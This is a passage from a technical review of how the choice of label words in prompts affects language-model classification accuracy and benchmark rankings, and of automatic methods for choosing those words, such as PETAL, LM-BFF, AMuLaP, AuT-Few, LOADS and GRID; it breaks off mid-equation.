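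On AG News, after copying, the models also sometimes answered with the synonyms "science" or "technology" instead of "sci/tech". They seem to have kept the same category while using a different word for it.

Unrelated label words cost the smaller models much more accuracy in ordinary runs, without any copying:

| Model | MultiNLI, true/false | MultiNLI, cat/dog | AG News, topic names | AG News, foo/bar/baz/qux |
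|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 88.9% | 70.2% | 82.2% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.2% | 69.1% | 85.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.9% | 91.2% | 85.0% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.6% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 81.1% |

The larger models also lost accuracy on ANLI, a harder inference task. Replacing "true" and "false" with "cat" and "dog" lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy from 85.1% to 64.3% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 85.4% to 76.6%. Tao and colleagues chose the prompt format and number of examples for each model and task to get good accuracy, so an evaluator who uses one fixed prompt might see larger losses.

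The study doesn't establish that small models reach the correct answer internally and then fail to convert it into the right label word. Tao and colleagues concentrated on settings where accuracy was already adequate and skipped some of the worst ones, such as "foo" and "bar" on RTE for the two smallest models. They also say that they can't explain which features of a label word help or hurt.

Label drift could also be a failure of the second step, where the model reaches the correct decision but expresses it in another task's label words. Tao and colleagues didn't train their models on a sequence of tasks, so this too is a conjecture. One way to test it would be to copy activations between tasks in a model that shows label drift.

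## Can the choice of labels change which model or method looks better?

It can, if the labels help or hurt some systems more than others. If switching from "yes" and "no" to letters cost every model 15 points, the scores would be misleading but the ranking would stay the same. In this invented case, the switch affects two models differently:

| | yes/no | Letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
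| Model B | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| A's lead | +8 | −10 | −1 |

The models' average falls from 76 to 65, and an 11-point loss for both would leave A ahead. A loses its lead because its own score drops by 20 points while B's drops by only 2. To separate the two effects, write the score of model m under label mapping v as

s(m, v) = μ + a_m + b_v + c_mv

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is how much better or worse the model does across all the mappings, b_v is how much a mapping raises or lowers everyone's score, and c_mv is the extra effect of that mapping on that model. Subtracting B's score from A's removes μ and b_v:

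s(A, v) − s(B, v) = (a_A − a_B) + (c_Av − c_Bv)

In the example, a_A − a_B is −1, and the difference between the c terms is +9 with yes/no and −9 with letters. Only the c terms can change a ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that rate language learners' answers. A prompt can make all the ratings harsher or change which answers get the higher ratings.

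### Ranking changes in published results

Lee and colleagues conclude that the better answer format depends mainly on the task and is largely the same across models. If so, changing the format would mostly raise or lower all models' scores together.

Even so, changing the symbols can reorder models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, report that replacing letters such as "A:" with numbers such as "(1)" completely reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge. They then wrote 12 prompt templates and measured how well the model rankings agreed between templates, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 when a program compared the probabilities of the options, and 0.92 when the models wrote their answers and another language model judged them against the correct answer.

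Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. This is convincing for ARC-Challenge but less so for GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When human graders checked one model's answers to 50 GPQA questions, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions. The templates differed in more than their symbols, and the judged answers were written out, so neither the labels nor the judge alone accounts for the improvement.

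Removing the options can change rankings too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models only the question and had another model compare their answers with the correct one. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% across the models, and their order changed. Several small GPT models moved up, while some open models that had done well on multiple choice dropped sharply. Choosing an answer and producing one are different skills, so these changes don't necessarily mean that one format distorts the ranking. A small model fine-tuned on the options alone, without the questions, scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%.

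Some rankings stay the same when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots 150 questions about the news, once with five lettered options and once with none, and the chatbots ranked in the same order both times.

Small changes to the instructions can change which model looks better, even when the labels stay the same. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reworded the instructions given to eleven models, and this reversed the order of between 7.4% and 24.1% of model pairs, or roughly 4 to 13 of 55. One rewording moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

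Labels can also distort a comparison between methods when only one of them uses label words. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* compares a classification layer, which needs no label words, with training the model to write its answer. On the multi-label patent dataset, Mistral-7B's F1 with the classification layer was about 0.77. This was about 0.5 higher than when the model wrote its answers as letters or full names, but about 0.07 lower than when it wrote them as JSON lists, which could be parsed more reliably.

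### Two releases and ten sets of label names

*Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* compares two releases of Ru-Jev, a small typed decision model for Russian, on the same 1,000 requests. Each request belongs to one of 18 topics, such as weather, news or alarms. The newer release was trained on more versions of its label names, including English words written in Cyrillic letters.

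The test changes only the names of the topics. Each question has one correct option and four wrong ones, so guessing gives 0.20.

| Names for the topics | Older release | Newer release | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English keys | 0.957 | 0.962 | +0.005 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Russian words | 0.956 | 0.960 | +0.004 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Russian phrases | 0.881 | 0.957 | +0.076 | +0.02 to +0.14 |
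| Descriptive sentences | 0.939 | 0.958 | +0.019 | −0.001 to +0.04 |
| Code identifiers, such as ALARM_SCN | 0.856 | 0.889 | +0.033 | −0.01 to +0.09 |
| Department names | 0.835 | 0.869 | +0.034 | −0.03 to +0.12 |
| English-derived jargon | 0.633 | 0.855 | +0.222 | +0.09 to +0.37 |
| Office slang | 0.648 | 0.780 | +0.132 | +0.01 to +0.26 |
| Three-letter abbreviations | 0.403 | 0.379 | −0.024 | −0.18 to +0.17 |
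| Opaque letter codes | 0.265 | 0.270 | +0.005 | −0.08 to +0.09 |

Depending on the labels, the newer release scores from 0.270 to 0.962 on the same questions, a much wider range than any gap between the two releases. The releases would look equal on a benchmark that used the English keys, but the newer one would look much better on a benchmark that used jargon. No set of labels convincingly puts the older release ahead, because its small lead on abbreviations could easily be chance.

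The number of options also affects the gap between the releases. With all 18 topics on the list, the newer release's lead fell from 0.132 to 0.048 on slang but grew from 0.034 to 0.101 on department names.

The study computed the intervals by drawing 18 topics at random, with repeats allowed, and then drawing questions within each of those topics. The intervals are wide because one badly understood name can affect every question about its topic. With abbreviations, for example, the older release led by 0.060 after the study dropped one abbreviation that also appeared in training. A test that treated the questions as independent found this lead statistically significant (p = 0.017), but a single topic accounted for 52 of the 58 questions in it. Drawing topics as well as questions gave an interval of −0.20 to +0.12.

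The two releases differ in more than their label names, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra names. They were trained on different splits of the data and for different lengths of time. The newer one's training also included the Russian phrases for all 18 topics, while the older one's included them for only two. The jargon test wasn't blind, because the developer added the Cyrillic versions of English words specifically to raise that score, although the exact jargon labels were not training labels for these topics.

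Repeat training runs support the jargon result. With five options, the newer recipe's average lead over two runs was 0.159, while two runs of the same recipe differed by at most 0.074. The newer release didn't lead on every task. It scored 8.4 points lower on news headlines that neither release had trained on, but 5.6 points higher on a set of emotion labels.

The study also describes four mistakes in its own early comparisons, one of which came directly from label words. The newer release seemed much better at detecting toxic comments, scoring 0.954 against the older release's 0.722, but the test used five wordings of the labels and the older release had been trained on only one. With that wording, the older release scored 0.961.

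In another case, adding label names changed the random split of the data, and 90.3% of the new validation sentences for one task were in the older release's training data. The older release's score on that task fell from 0.909 to 0.650 on sentences it hadn't seen, about the same as the newer release's 0.647. In a third error, a summary based on half the questions appeared beside a table based on all 10,157. On the full set, each release answered 8,120 correctly.

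The last mistake affected the repeat runs. The developer checked the training data against an outdated copy that lacked the new label names. The number of rows matched, so the check passed. Counting the distinct label strings revealed the error, since one task had 120 instead of 198.

### The advantage of choosing label words on extra data

A team that tries many label mappings and reports the best has an advantage over a team that tries one. If ten mappings are equally good but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten will score about 4.6 points too high on average. Choosing the mapping on separate labelled data and then reporting a new test score removes this inflation, but any real gain still comes from using more labelled examples than "few-shot" suggests.

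In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho measured how much extra held-out examples help in choosing a prompt. They gave GPT-3 and smaller models five examples of each task and chose a prompt by cross-validation, which tests each example in turn using the others as worked examples. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts picked on held-out data. Cross-validation recovered only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

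Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, a few-shot fine-tuning method, on SuperGLUE, a group of eight language tasks that includes RTE, BoolQ and COPA. ADAPET's published average was 77.3, ahead of two earlier methods at 76.8 and 74.1. When the researchers chose two of its training settings using only the 32 available examples, its average fell to 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection rule, which put it behind both earlier methods.

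That reversal is somewhat unfair to ADAPET, because the earlier methods kept their published scores and, as Perez and colleagues suspect, their designers probably used validation data too. The experiments also concern prompts and training settings, not just label words. But the same problem has occurred with label names in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Perez and colleagues found from its code that the developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples before reporting "zero-shot" accuracy.

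Prompt choice can also change the ranking of embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and classification. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults, which moved that model from fifth place to third. When the others got their worst prompts instead, any model given its best prompt could come first, including the one that normally came last. OLMES also keeps the better of two scores, but it uses the same two formats for every model, and its documentation states this rule.

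Two few-shot benchmarks from 2021 tried to limit this advantage. *RAFT*, by Alex, Lifland and colleagues, has 11 classification tasks taken from practical work. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples, no validation set, and a readable default name for every class. If a dataset had no class names, the organisers wrote them. They warn that labels such as 0 and 1 can make a model look less capable than it would be in practice, where someone would instead use labels like "about literature" and "about movies".

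*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) also calls for readable labels and no validation data. Unlike RAFT, it forbids extra unlabelled data from the test tasks. It gives every method the same randomly drawn sets of examples and reports confidence intervals and individual results as well as averages.

Neither set of rules requires a test with other label names. RAFT collects only the predicted classes, so submissions don't show which label words a system used internally. For RAFT's own GPT-3 baseline, Alex and colleagues put a number in front of each of the 77 default names in a banking task, because the program scored only the first token of each name and many names began with the same token.

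### Checks that a benchmark can run

The simplest precaution is to publish one label mapping, with its template and readout, and use it for every system. This takes almost no work and stops teams from choosing words that suit their own model. But it can't show whether the published words favour one system. In the invented comparison, a test using only yes/no would show that model A wins, but not that B would win with letters. One system may also have trained on the published words, as happened with the toxicity labels.

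Running several mappings can reveal these differences. The benchmark should choose them in advance and report the mean and spread of each system's scores, along with the gap between systems under every mapping. Suppose A scores 78 and B 71 with "true" and "false". A's leads are now +8, −10 and +7, which average 1.7, so A is back in front. With k mappings, the standard error of the average lead is

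SE = s_d / √k

where s_d is the standard deviation of the leads. Here it is 10.1 / √3, or 5.8 points, so the data don't show which model is better. Treating the mappings as a random sample is itself an assumption, and three is a very small sample.

Ten mappings need about ten times as many model runs as one, and halving the standard error takes four times as many mappings. The average also depends on which mappings the organisers consider reasonable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over prompts reduces the error they introduce but can't remove the effect of a scoring method they all share. Ten mappings scored with the same faulty answer parser would still give a biased result, so the benchmark should report a second readout separately.

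A control with neutral names shows how much a system depends on the everyday meaning of the labels. The benchmark replaces "yes" and "no" with symbols defined in the prompt. Sun and colleagues say that a related test, which swaps names between definitions, takes two extra runs per question and doesn't need correct answers, although comparing accuracy does.

However, no symbol is neutral for every model. Across 15 pairs of random strings, swapping the names changed between 2.0% and 31.6% of Open-Jev's decisions, so testing one pair isn't enough. Neutral names can also be easier for a model than ordinary ones. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), where the classes have a natural order, neutral identifiers raised accuracy by 6.5 points over numbers. Ordinary words raised it by only 1.3 points and made the answers much more sensitive to the order of the labels. A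 score with neutral names is therefore best reported alongside scores with other names, rather than treated as the model's true ability.

Resampling labels as well as questions needs no further model runs if the benchmark has kept the individual answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends scoring every model on the same random sample each time, because separate samples would lose the pairing between the models' answers. The method works poorly with few classes. A yes/no task has only two labels to draw from, so resampling whole tasks would work better for a benchmark made of such tasks. Even with 18 labels, the Ru-Jev intervals are approximate, and they don't account for how results would change with a different set of names or another training run.

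Label wording isn't always the largest source of uncertainty. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) finds that variation between subjects matters more than variation between prompts. Spending the whole budget on extra mappings for a handful of tasks could therefore fail to reduce the larger source of uncertainty.

Finally, a benchmark should count wrong decisions separately from answers it can't recognise. Suppose model A gets 72 answers right and 28 wrong, while model B gets 70 right and 10 wrong and gives 20 answers that match no label. A has the higher accuracy, but B may be making better decisions. Satla and Nagaraj treat missing answers as unavailable instead of wrong. This separates the two problems, but it can inflate the score of a model that tends to give unrecognisable answers to hard questions, so the number of dropped answers should be reported beside the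 score. A method that compares only label probabilities never produces an unrecognised answer, but the total probability on the permitted labels can partly substitute for that count.

Someone still has to read the unmatched answers, but a language model can do this. Chandak and colleagues found that matching free answers cost no more overall than multiple choice, mainly because the models being tested wrote shorter answers when they had no options. The grading model works much better when it has the correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the correct answer agreed almost perfectly with rule-based grading (0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A 671-billion-parameter model without the correct answer reached 0.72.

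A judge model is itself sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and repeated each instruction to measure how often verdicts changed without rewording. On all four tasks, rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. These judges had no correct answer to compare against, so the results may overstate the problem for judges that only match responses to a known answer. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that rankings change even when the judge checks factual answers. Across five versions of the judge's prompt, GPT-4o ranged from first to third among four models, and Qwen3p6-Plus ranged from first to fourth.

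Benchmark designers can limit this risk by having people check a sample of the unmatched answers and repeating the judging with a second prompt.

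## Can good label words be found automatically when the task is known?

When the task is known, programs can find label words that score about as well as hand-chosen ones and sometimes better. The gains are mostly small, and some come from other changes made at the same time. Nearly all of these methods start from something a person prepared, such as a template, a list of candidates or the dataset's class names.

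### Many mappings and few examples

With a vocabulary V and k classes, there are about |V|^k possible mappings from classes to label words. If a program considers 10,000 words, a two-class task has 100 million mappings and a ten-class task has 10⁴⁰. The program can't try them all, and even if it could, a few labelled examples wouldn't be enough to identify the best one.

Suppose the program tests the 100 million mappings on 16 examples, and each mapping's predictions are no better than coin flips. Each mapping has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 right, so about 1,500 of them would have perfect scores by luck. Real mappings aren't independent coin flips, but a perfect score on so few examples is still weak evidence that a mapping is good. The methods below therefore rely more on the probabilities that a language model gives to candidate words than on counting correct answers.

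### Searching one class at a time

Schick and Schütze included an automatic search in PET (Pattern-Exploiting Training), their 2020 method for few-shot fine-tuning. To find a word for class c, the search keeps the other classes' words fixed and gives each candidate word t a score:

score(t) = (average of q(c | x) over the examples of class c) − (average of q(c | x) over all other examples)

Here q(c | x) is the probability of class c when t is its label word, rescaled over the label words of all the classes. A good label word is probable for examples of its own class and improbable for examples of other classes.

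The other classes have no words at the start, so the program gives them random ones. It averages each candidate's score over 250 such assignments, then draws new assignments that favor high-scoring words. After five rounds, it keeps the ten best words for each class. With 50 training examples, the search produced sensible words for restaurant reviews, such as "worthless" for one star. It failed on the inference task MNLI, where the words for "neutral" included "sales", "Detroit" and "revenue".

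*Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* introduced PETAL, which needs no random starting words. It handles each class separately, as a yes-or-no decision about whether an example belongs to that class. With k classes and |V| candidate words, this replaces one search through |V|^k combinations with k searches through |V| words.

Cross-entropy is an obvious measure of how well a word t suits a class, but it barely penalizes words that also fit examples of other classes. Let q_t(x) be the probability of t in the blank, out of the whole vocabulary. Cross-entropy adds −log q_t(x) for each example of the class and −log(1 − q_t(x)) for each of the others. Because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words, q_t(x) is usually tiny, which makes the second term almost zero. On Yahoo Questions, cross-entropy selected "the", "Your" and "reader"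 for one class after another.

PETAL replaces it with a likelihood ratio:

L(t) = − Σ log [q_t(x) / (1 − q_t(x))] − w · Σ log [(1 − q_t(x)) / q_t(x)]

The first sum covers the examples in the class, and the second covers the others. The weight w is the number of examples in the class divided by the number outside it, which keeps the larger group from dominating. The method selects the word with the lowest L.

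In this invented example, the program is looking for a word for "Sports" and has one sports article and one business article, so w is 1:

| Word | Probability for the sports article | Probability for the business article | Cross-entropy | Likelihood-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.41 | 0.00 |
| sports | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.91 | −3.01 |

Cross-entropy ranks "the" above "sports" because "the" is more probable than "sports" for the sports article. The likelihood ratio ranks "sports" higher because it is 20 times as probable for the sports article as for the business article, while "the" is equally probable for both.

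The ratio takes no account of how common a word is, so it can favour rare strings such as "phylogen" for science. PETAL therefore starts from 10,000 frequent words in the task's unlabelled texts and keeps, for each class, the 1,000 that the model finds most probable for that class's examples. It then selects ten words per class and averages their scores. These are the accuracies with 50 training examples:

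| Label words | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.3% | 83.4% | 47.0% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| PET's search | 55.2% | 85.0% | 58.2% | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| PETAL | 55.9% | 84.2% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Chosen by hand | 60.0% | 86.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

All four rows use the same model, templates and unlabelled data, so the differences come from the words. The hand-chosen words did best on every dataset. They beat random words by only 2.9 points on AG's News but by 19.2 points on Yahoo.

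### Trying out the candidates, or using several at once

LM-BFF, the method in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, uses more computation to test mappings. For each class, it normally keeps the 100 words to which the model gives the highest probability on that class's examples, so a two-class task has 10,000 combinations. It selects the 100 combinations with the highest accuracy on the training examples before any fine-tuning, fine-tunes a model with each, and picks the one that performs best on a second labelled set as large as the training set.

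With 16 training examples per class and hand-written templates, the automatic words did slightly worse than manual ones on SST-2 (91.5% against 92.7%) and on the inference task SNLI (75.6% against 77.2%). They did better on the question-classification task TREC (87.0% against 84.8%) and on MRPC (an F1 of 77.2 against 74.5). Both gains may be noise, because the manual scores there had standard deviations of about five points across different training samples. The TREC search also wasn't fully automatic, since it kept only candidates close in meaning to the manual words.

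Some of the words that LM-BFF found make little sense as labels. One highly ranked mapping for SNLI was "Hi" for entailment, "Watch" for neutral and "Worse" for contradiction. Fine-tuning can make odd labels usable. On SST-2, a model fine-tuned with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative scored 91.5%, close to the 92.7% with "great" and "terrible". Swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered accuracy to 83.2%. The 32 training examples weren't enough to overcome the reversed meanings, although 2,400 examples were enough in the RTE experiment.

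A simpler method, AMuLaP, doesn't fine-tune any models during the search. Wang, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting*, average the model's word probabilities over the examples of each class. They assign every word in the vocabulary to the class where its average is highest, then keep the most probable words in each class. The probability of a class is the sum over its set of words S(c):

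P(c | x) = Σ P(v | T(x)), for all v in S(c)

Adding up the probabilities of related words also reduces the competition between synonyms. Results were much better when each word was assigned to only one class. On SST-2, "good" was among the ten most probable words for both positive and negative reviews. When Wang and colleagues let classes share words, the average score after fine-tuning fell from 66.8 to 56.9.

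They also compared the methods using the same templates, with 16 examples per class, on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests:

| Label words | Average without fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 50.2 | 64.3 |
| PETAL | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| LM-BFF | 51.6 | 66.1 |
| AMuLaP | 52.9 | 66.8 |
| Random, several per class | not tested | 62.2 |

Here two automatic methods beat manual words on average. But nearly half of AMuLaP's 2.5-point lead after fine-tuning comes from CoLA, where it scored 18.3 against 9.3 for manual words. Random words scored 31.0 on that task, so the gain is weak evidence that AMuLaP found good labels. On RTE, manual words beat AMuLaP by 3.2 points.

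Wang and colleagues also argue that labelling more examples often takes less effort than finding good templates and label words. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning caught up at about 64 examples per class.

### Automatic prompts for an instruction-tuned model

All these experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in blanks. Aly, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, instead used T0, a three-billion-parameter model already trained to follow written instructions on many tasks. On 12 datasets with 32 examples per class, they compared their system, AuT-Few, with T-Few, which trains a small number of added parameters and uses several handcrafted prompts per task.

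Aly and colleagues began by changing one part of T-Few's prompts at a time. The template had little effect on the average score, which was 62.8 with no template text, 62.9 with random words, 64.0 with a general instruction and 64.2 with handcrafted templates. The label words mattered more. Random ones lowered the average to 57.7, while one well-chosen set for each dataset raised it to 66.2. They picked those sets by hand from the existing options. If they did so after seeing the test scores, 66.2 is a best case that someone choosing in advance might not reach.

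The datasets' own class names did about as well as the handcrafted words, even when those names didn't fit the question. For example, T0 could learn to answer a yes-or-no question with "entailment".

AuT-Few finds its templates among those that T0 saw in training. It keeps the ones with the right number of inputs and picks the five most similar to the task's field names, such as "premise" and "hypothesis". For RTE, most of the results are questions about whether one sentence paraphrases another. The program then considers three sets of label words:

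| Source of the words | Words for RTE |
|---|---|
| The dataset's class names | entailment, not_entailment |
| Words that T0 finds distinctively probable for each class | Yes, No |
| Topic words from the texts of each class | scandal, dictator |

AuT-Few chooses among them by adding two normalised scores. The first is F1 in three-fold cross-validation on the labelled examples. The second is the average log-probability of the label words on the test inputs, which doesn't require the correct answers. AuT-Few therefore needs a batch of test inputs before it can answer any of them, and it has more information than a method that sees each input separately.

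AuT-Few averaged 66.3 across 12 datasets, compared with 64.2 for T-Few, but T-Few did better on eight of them. On Amazon-CF, where the task is to spot statements about things that didn't happen, AuT-Few scored 59.0 and T-Few 24.0, on a scale where 0 is chance. Without that dataset, AuT-Few would have been 0.9 points behind on average. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, AuT-Few's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 70.2% for T-Few, though that test has only 104 items.

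Even the Amazon-CF gain probably has little to do with label words. AuT-Few also uses different templates, trains more parameters and averages its predictions over templates. Aly and colleagues ran the same system with handcrafted prompts, which makes for a much better comparison:

| Examples per class | T-Few, handcrafted prompts | AuT-Few, handcrafted prompts | AuT-Few, automatic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
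| 16 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| 32 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

With 32 examples per class, the handcrafted version scored 61.7 on Amazon-CF, slightly better than the automatic one. It also had the higher average at every size, although its lead almost disappeared with 64 examples. The 16-example figure is less certain because the handcrafted scores printed for individual datasets are identical to those for 32 examples and don't match the printed average.

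Searching for label words improved little on the dataset's existing class names. AuT-Few averaged 65.5 with only those names, 63.3 with only words to which T0 assigned high probability, and 62.2 with only topic words. Choosing among all three sets gave 66.3, a gain of 0.8 points over the class names alone. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points.

Strange words can also pass cross-validation. On a set of product reviews, AuT-Few chose "mp3player" for negative and "ipod" for positive, and still averaged 92.5% accuracy. The dataset is easy enough that all three sets of words had scored within 0.6 points of each other.

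A poor choice of label words lowered the score more on RAFT's hate-speech task. AuT-Few scored 0.350, against 0.517 with handcrafted prompts, and Aly and colleagues blame the label words. In their example, "Sports" stands for hate speech and "World" for its absence. This task accounts for more than half of the 2.6 points by which automatic prompts trailed handcrafted ones on RAFT.

### Choosing names from unlabelled text

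Labels can also be chosen without any labelled examples or training. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) studies prompts that list the permitted answers but give no worked examples. Its main task is stance classification, where the model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Datasets for this task use many pairs of label names, including "for" and "against", "pro" and "con", and "agree" and "refute".

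Between 31 and 248 sets of label names were tested on each of nine stance datasets. For all three models, the best and worst sets differed by more than 0.1 in F1 on every dataset, and by more than 0.2 on over half of them. On one dataset, Llama 3.1's F1 ranged from 0.300 to 0.898. These gaps are between the extremes of many trials, so two sensible sets would usually score closer together.

Changing the order of the names mattered less on average, usually moving F1 by less than 0.08, though some good sets of names lost more than 0.2. Longer names such as "agree with the claim" also had little effect on average. Explaining what each name meant only sometimes helped. On a three-class dataset, explanations raised Llama 3's worst score from 0.388 to 0.560 but lowered Flan-T5's from 0.487 to 0.378.

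The selection method, LOADS, looks inside the model. It records the activations N of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer as the model produces the first token of its answer, then calculates their kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[(N − μ)⁴] / (E[(N − μ)²])²

Here μ is the average activation. Kurtosis is high when a few neurons have extreme values. For example, ten activations have a kurtosis of 1 if five are −1 and five are 1, but 8.1 if nine are 0 and one is 10. For each set of label names, LOADS averages the kurtosis over 100 unlabelled texts, then selects the set with the lowest average.

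This rule rests on a correlation, and nobody has established why fewer extreme activations should go with better labels. For Llama 3, the rank correlation between kurtosis and F1 was between −0.17 and −0.58 on all 11 datasets, including two topic datasets. For Flan-T5-xl, it ranged from −0.60 to +0.24. The gains over the original names differ between models in much the same way:

| Model | Datasets where LOADS scored higher, out of 11 | Average change in F1 |
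|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 11 | +0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 | +0.068 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 6, with one tie | +0.006 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3 billion) | 7 | +0.003 |
| Flan-T5-xxl (13 billion) | 7 | +0.001 |

LOADS clearly helped the two Llama models. For the other three, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On AG News, LOADS lowered Flan-T5-xxl's score from 0.918 to 0.774. Li and colleagues point out that Flan-T5 had trained on that dataset, which probably gave the original label names an advantage.

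LOADS still needs some human help. WordNet (a dictionary of related words) and the language model Claude supplied the candidates, and a person removed unsuitable ones. Li and colleagues also made sure the 100 texts included every class, which requires some knowledge of the labels.

For Llama 3, LOADS picked "endorse" and "deny" on every stance dataset, but it often picked different words for other models. In a benchmark, giving each model its own best label words could reduce the bias from using one fixed set, but the models would no longer receive the same prompt.

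### Doing without label words

Another option is to use no label words. SetFit, introduced by Tunstall and colleagues in 2022, fine-tunes a model that turns texts into vectors, so that texts from the same class end up close together. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from the vector. PERFECT, introduced the same year by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, learns new vectors for the classes during fine-tuning and replaces the handwritten template with small trainable modules.

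A badly chosen label word can't hurt these methods, but they don't use what the model has already learned about a good one. They also need examples of every class. RAFT's banking task has 77 classes and only 50 labelled examples, so even SetFit had to use the class names there.

In the comparison by Aly and colleagues, SetFit averaged 59.0, below both T-Few and AuT-Few. It scored 60.1 on Amazon-CF, the best of the three, and 71.9% on an emotion dataset, above T-Few's 65.4%. But on RTE it scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing, while T-Few scored 82.5%.

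That gap also reflects a difference in models, since SetFit used one about a ninth the size of T0 and without T0's instruction training. When AuT-Few used BART0, an instruction-trained model about the size of SetFit's, it led by only 1.3 points on ten of the datasets. That lead came entirely from RTE, and SetFit was slightly ahead on the other nine taken together.

### Why these methods need to know the task

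Every search that uses labelled examples first groups them by class, which makes sense only within one task. If class 1 of CoLA were combined with class 1 of RTE, PETAL would look for a word that suits both well-formed sentences and sentence pairs in which the second doesn't follow from the first. No such word would be a useful label for either task. SetFit would have the same problem because it would try to move these unrelated texts close together.

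Unlabelled examples don't avoid this problem. LOADS needs a list of suitable names and a prompt that describes the task. AuT-Few uses its test inputs to choose the label words, so those inputs must also be known to come from the same dataset. If they came from a mix of tasks, AuT-Few could choose words for one task because they suited inputs from the others.

Someone who knows the tasks during training can run a separate search for each, but the system must still work out which task's mapping applies to a new input. Tiwari and colleagues designed GRID for this situation. Separate searches can also give the same word conflicting meanings. AMuLaP prevents two classes in one task from sharing a word, but it doesn't compare words across tasks. It chose "Indeed" and "Also" for entailment in MNLI and for "not_entailment" in RTE.

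## How does automatic label inference work when the task is unknown?

GRID, the system built by Tiwari and colleagues, renames each task's labels automatically and then forces the model to answer with one of the new names. They argue that hand-written conversions, such as 0 to "negative", vary between datasets and make it harder for one model to handle many tasks. They direct this criticism at Progressive Prompts and at SHLPT, a 2024 method that starts each new task's prompt from those of similar earlier tasks. GRID greatly reduces forgetting, but nearly all of the improvement comes from restricting the model's answers. The experiments don't show that the automatic names are better than hand-written ones.

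### One COPA question, step by step

In the COPA item about the man who lost a competition, the first option is that somebody sabotaged it, and the second is that he intimidated his competitors. The first option is correct, so the stored label is 0.

GRID begins by choosing which training examples to learn from. A small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors of each class into C groups. To get k examples per class, GRID keeps the k/C examples closest to the centre of each group, measured by

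sim(e, c) = e · c / (‖e‖ ‖c‖)

where e is the example's vector and c is the centre. Random examples fill any places left over. The aim is to cover the variety within a class, such as the different sports in AG News. This does little for COPA, where the items labelled 0 have nothing in common except that the first option is right. COPA also has only 400 training items, and GRID's usual limit is 1,000 per class.

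GRID then identifies the task. It compares the label names and the structure of the input with a list of known task types. The labels "positive" and "negative" point to sentiment analysis, for example, and a premise and hypothesis with "entailment" and "contradiction" point to inference. If no rule fits, GRID asks a small general-purpose language model, such as Phi-3.5, to name the task and replace any uninformative labels:

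(t*, Ỹ) = LLM(x, Y)

Here x is a sample input, Y is its set of candidate labels, t* is the type of task and Ỹ is the renamed set.

For COPA, the labels 0 and 1 match no rule by themselves. A rule might still recognise the two options and the word "cause"; otherwise the item goes to the helper model. GRID replaces the labels with "choice1" and "choice2". Tiwari and colleagues show these outputs for five COPA items but don't say whether a rule or the helper model produced the names. The result is odd because, in the same paper, they call "choice1" and "choice2" ambiguous without the task, although these labels describe the decision better than "false" and "true".

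At test time, T5 receives the question after a series of soft prompts from earlier tasks. Progressive Prompts would have 15 of these after 15 tasks, while GRID merges the ones it judges redundant and keeps about five. *Constrained decoding* then limits the answer to the permitted labels. The model gives every token v_j in its vocabulary a score z_j, and GRID applies a mask M to the scores:

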